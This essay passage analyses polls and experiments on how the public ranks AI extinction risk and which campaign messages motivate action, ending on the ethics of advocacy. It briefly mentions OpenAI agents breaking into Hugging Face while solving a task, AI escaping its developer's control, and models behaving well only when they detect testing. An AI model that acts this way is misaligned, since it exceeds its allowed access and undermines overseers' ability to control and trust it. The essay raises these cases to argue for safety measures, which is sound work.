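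People disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of the rankings was 2.73, but it would have been 2.29 if the answers had been spread evenly from first place to eighth. So an unusual number of people must have ranked it near the top or near the bottom. This matters to campaigners, who need a minority of committed supporters more than they need mild support from a majority.

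Car crashes came last. Shulman and Thornley compare the risk from AI with the risk of dying on the road. The comparison fairly describes the size of the AI risk, but it may not impress people who already accept the risk of a crash whenever they drive.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most people thought the actual risk was lower than the threshold they gave. If they set priorities by comparing the two numbers, somebody could persuade them by raising their estimate of the risk or by lowering their threshold.

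Two experiments suggest that they don't. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This was meant to make them notice how much worse human extinction would be. It worked, lowering the chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%. But when they compared extinction with five ordinary issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64, against 0.54 for the other half, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

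In the second experiment, some of the 568 American participants took a 10–15 minute course in multiplying an event's probability by the size of its consequences. Most of them learned to do it, but the trained group's priorities were almost identical to those of the untrained group, at −0.69 and −0.68. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

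This is discouraging for the near-term case, which requires people to multiply in just this way. But neither experiment was about AI, and a short online exercise is a weak test of whether arguments can change priorities. The untrained groups in the two experiments also leaned in opposite directions (0.54 and −0.68). That gap is far larger than any effect of the lessons, so the surrounding questions may affect these answers more than the argument does.

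Some people may also think the world already spends a lot on the problem. The median American in the survey guessed that 2% of global income is spent on reducing the risk of extinction and thought it should be 11%. Greaves and Tarsney put actual spending at about 0.001%, so the guess was about 2,000 times too high. Telling people the true figure might be more useful than teaching them about probability, though Coleman and colleagues didn't test that.

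Real elections give people many more issues to choose from than a list of eight. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports an October Gallup poll in which voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. The same month, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that inflation, the leading issue for four years, had become more important than ever. A politician could believe both these polls and Quinnipiac's and still conclude that AI will not decide many votes.

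### Messages that might lead to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to testing what makes people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions with four messages in each, so they saw every message three or four times.

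Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill the listener, did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The authors work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want to build public support for AI regulation, and they had reasons to favour messages about everyday harms before they ran this test. But they also believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look unpersuasive.

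The method has limits too. A forced choice shows which message people preferred, but the losing message might still move some of them. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist hurt the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy line could have done the same to existential risk. Above all, participants said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did.

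In June 2025, a separate survey by the Seismic Foundation asked about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries about AI. Similar shares were concerned about jobs (57%) and human relationships (60%), and Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% across various polls. Differences between the themes appeared only when people were forced to pick one message over another. The shares of worried people alone would suggest that the themes were equally promising.

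Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk is a weak motivator. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they respond poorly to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, since it influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. They admit having no direct experimental evidence that any of the three explanations applies to AI.

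A further problem with the third explanation is that most people who worry about jobs do not seem to be worrying about their own. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers fear technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. But in a 2025 poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Part of the appeal of the jobs theme may be sympathy for others, or simply that everybody knows what unemployment looks like.

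Self-interest is also a poor motive for political action. As an earlier section showed, a selfish person who accepts the near-term case should want everyone to pay for AI safety but has almost no reason to donate or even vote. She might agree in every poll and do nothing. The same is true of a selfish person worried about her job, so this can't explain why arguments about jobs beat arguments about extinction. But it suggests that "you may die" is a better reason for supporting a law than for joining a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues count a group they call World Guardians among the easiest to mobilise. World Guardians readily vote and sign petitions, and they feel that their own jobs are fairly safe. They are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

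### Whether one worry helps another

If jobs and children are the better subjects, a campaigner might hope to start there and move on to catastrophe. Critics of the existential risk debate fear that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from everyday harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks instead.

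Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that criticism in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious such outcomes were, and in the third, they rated all three.

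The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they appeared to make immediate harms seem less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Whichever headlines they read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

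This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't stop the public from caring about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't settle whether discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers or parliaments, where space and time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to sign a petition, but their article doesn't give the result.

Moving people in the other direction, from concern about everyday harms to concern about catastrophe, may be harder. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. If voters do demand protection for their jobs, a government might respond with retraining schemes, unemployment benefits or a tax on automation. These could all be worthwhile, but none would make an AI system less likely to help a terrorist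 or escape its developer's control.

Concern about child safety may lead to more useful laws. After news reports linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides, online searches for AI regulation rose much more than they had after the 2023 statement on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same concern could produce mandatory testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that this is "not automatic", because politicians might stop at age limits and parental controls. Even mandatory testing would help only if it covered those larger dangers, since checking how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager doesn't show whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon.

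Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests of scripts that moved from present problems such as jobs, children and data centres to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. Engagious played the scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August and recorded their reactions with dials as they listened.

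In the first round, the scripts supported the claim about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is unsurprising, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

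Engagious gives no sample size and used focus groups, not a randomised experiment. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The Hugging Face story may therefore explain only part of the result. Still, the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' point about *The Day After*, that people take a danger more seriously when something like it has already happened.

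Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If voters in general respond the same way, campaigners could win support for some protection against catastrophe without convincing anyone that it is likely. Fear of catastrophe might add urgency, which the tests did not measure. The groups also heard an optimistic script and doubted its promises of much longer, healthier lives. Few participants therefore seemed likely to become the accelerationists whom William MacAskill feared the near-term case would create.

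### Preventing catastrophe for other reasons

Seth Baum suggested a more indirect approach in 2015. Baum, who accepts the longtermist argument himself, cited a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year. At that rate, a life saved in 20 years counts for about 1/87 of a life saved today, so a catastrophe in 20 years that killed all eight billion people would count for as little as 92 million deaths now. Discounting this steep also weakens the near-term case unless the danger is very close, so Baum looked for reasons that do not depend on catastrophe.

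One way to persuade people is to stress co-benefits, a precaution's other benefits. Cutting carbon emissions can save money on heating, and peace is good for trade. Better public health systems help with both ordinary and catastrophic epidemics, so governments can improve them without first agreeing on how bad a pandemic could get. Baum mentioned that an AI system designed to be safe for humanity could also help with other social problems.

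Baum's other suggestion was mainstreaming, which means building prevention into things people already do. A town that is revising its street plan can make itself safer from hurricanes at the same time, and is much more likely to do that than to start a separate hurricane programme. He thought AI rules could similarly be part of general regulation for new technologies. Today, a company might add checks for dangerous behaviour to the tests it already runs before a release, or have the security team that guards its trade secrets also protect its models from theft.

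These methods don't rely on philosophy or fear. They also partly avoid the free-rider problem, because a hospital that buys reliable software benefits from it directly. But they work best for precautions that people nearly wanted anyway. A customer will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but has much less reason to pay for research into whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Pursuing these commercial benefits may also speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

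Baum guessed that people could remove most of the total risk of global catastrophe without appealing to the far future, but he had no estimate of the share and called for research to produce one. He acknowledged that some measures require too much sacrifice to justify this way, such as giving up a dangerous technology altogether, which for AI would mean losing its benefits. He thought the far future could still inspire people to support those measures, emotionally as well as intellectually, because many find meaning in contributing to something larger than themselves.

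### Reasons that people gave in public

The 2023 statement was unusual in mentioning only extinction. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In it, the institute asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. In October 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. In the introduction, the institute listed the loss of livelihoods, freedom and dignity, risks to national security, and "even potential human extinction". Listing several concerns can attract signatures from people who otherwise agree on little.

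The warnings from AI company staff in September 2026 were closest to the near-term case. According to Blaze Media, several former and current Anthropic employees said that AI could kill everyone if people weren't careful. The same month, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of this happening within a decade. People can find that alarming without caring about the far future. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued for developing new models more slowly for safety.

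Lawmakers often gave different reasons. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports on a forum in Washington that month, where the main speakers were the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Sanders complained that the public had "virtually no input into the AI revolution" and that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making the decisions. In a video, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing to prevent "grave harm". Sanders had also proposed banning superintelligence, but Trump rejected the ban because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

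None of these reasons depends on concern for the far future, which supports Alexander's view that campaigners don't need to appeal to it. But Sanders's complaint at the forum was about power, and it would stand even if AI had no chance of killing anybody, so it also appeals to people who think extinction is science fiction. It also leads to a somewhat different remedy. Putting superintelligence under democratic control might solve the problem of a few billionaires being in charge, but a misaligned superintelligence could kill people no matter who had it built.

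The near-term case can address more of the public's fears than the usual story about rogue machines. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who wants to prevent deaths has no reason to prefer either subject, since a virus that someone engineered with AI could kill people just as a hostile AI could. A speaker who begins with misuse therefore starts with the threat that more people already worry about.

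The reasons people give in public are weak evidence of their private motives. Politicians choose reasons they expect voters to like, and a researcher who thinks constantly about the far future might well talk to a journalist about the next decade.

### Giving reasons you do not chiefly hold

Baum gave a mostly practical answer to the question of whether that researcher is being dishonest. The far future benefits from a precaution whatever the motive behind it, and he expected few people to mind that their actions also helped later generations. He added that it can be disrespectful to expect people to drop everything because a researcher has decided that the far future matters more, and that it is more courteous to find out what they care about.

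A longtermist can honestly tell a father that AI might kill his children, even if her own main reason for preventing it is the trillions of people who might live later. She believes the claim, and it gives him a good reason to act. Similarly, a dentist who cares more about a patient's gums isn't lying when she tells him that flossing will save money on fillings. Most people have several reasons for what they do, and they don't have to list them all in order of importance.

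She would deceive him if she exaggerated, for example by quoting Hubinger's 10% when she believes the risk is 1%, or by describing the Hugging Face break-in as an attempt to seize power when the agents were trying to solve a problem. It would be just as bad to tell warehouse workers that a safety-testing law will protect their jobs when she expects that it won't. Campaigners who choose their subject from a table of message scores will be tempted to make such claims, because the best-scoring reason may have little to do with the law they want.

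A case is harder to judge when everything she says is true but she wants more than her stated reason can support. In the earlier example of a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 1,400-year life for the survivors, waiting a year was worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. For someone who valued humanity's survival as highly as all those long lives, 0.35 points was enough. Now suppose a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.5 points. The delay is worth it by her values but not by the father's, if he cares only about people alive today, because more of them would die waiting than the delay would save. If she tells him only that AI might kill his children, he may vote for something he would reject if he knew the rest.

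So she can reasonably leave out her main reason when both reasons support the same policy, as they usually do for testing and security. When they don't, she should tell him that her support for the delay depends on people who haven't been born. She also has a selfish reason to be open, since Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, and an opponent could easily use a paper like theirs to accuse every campaigner for child safety of having a hidden agenda.
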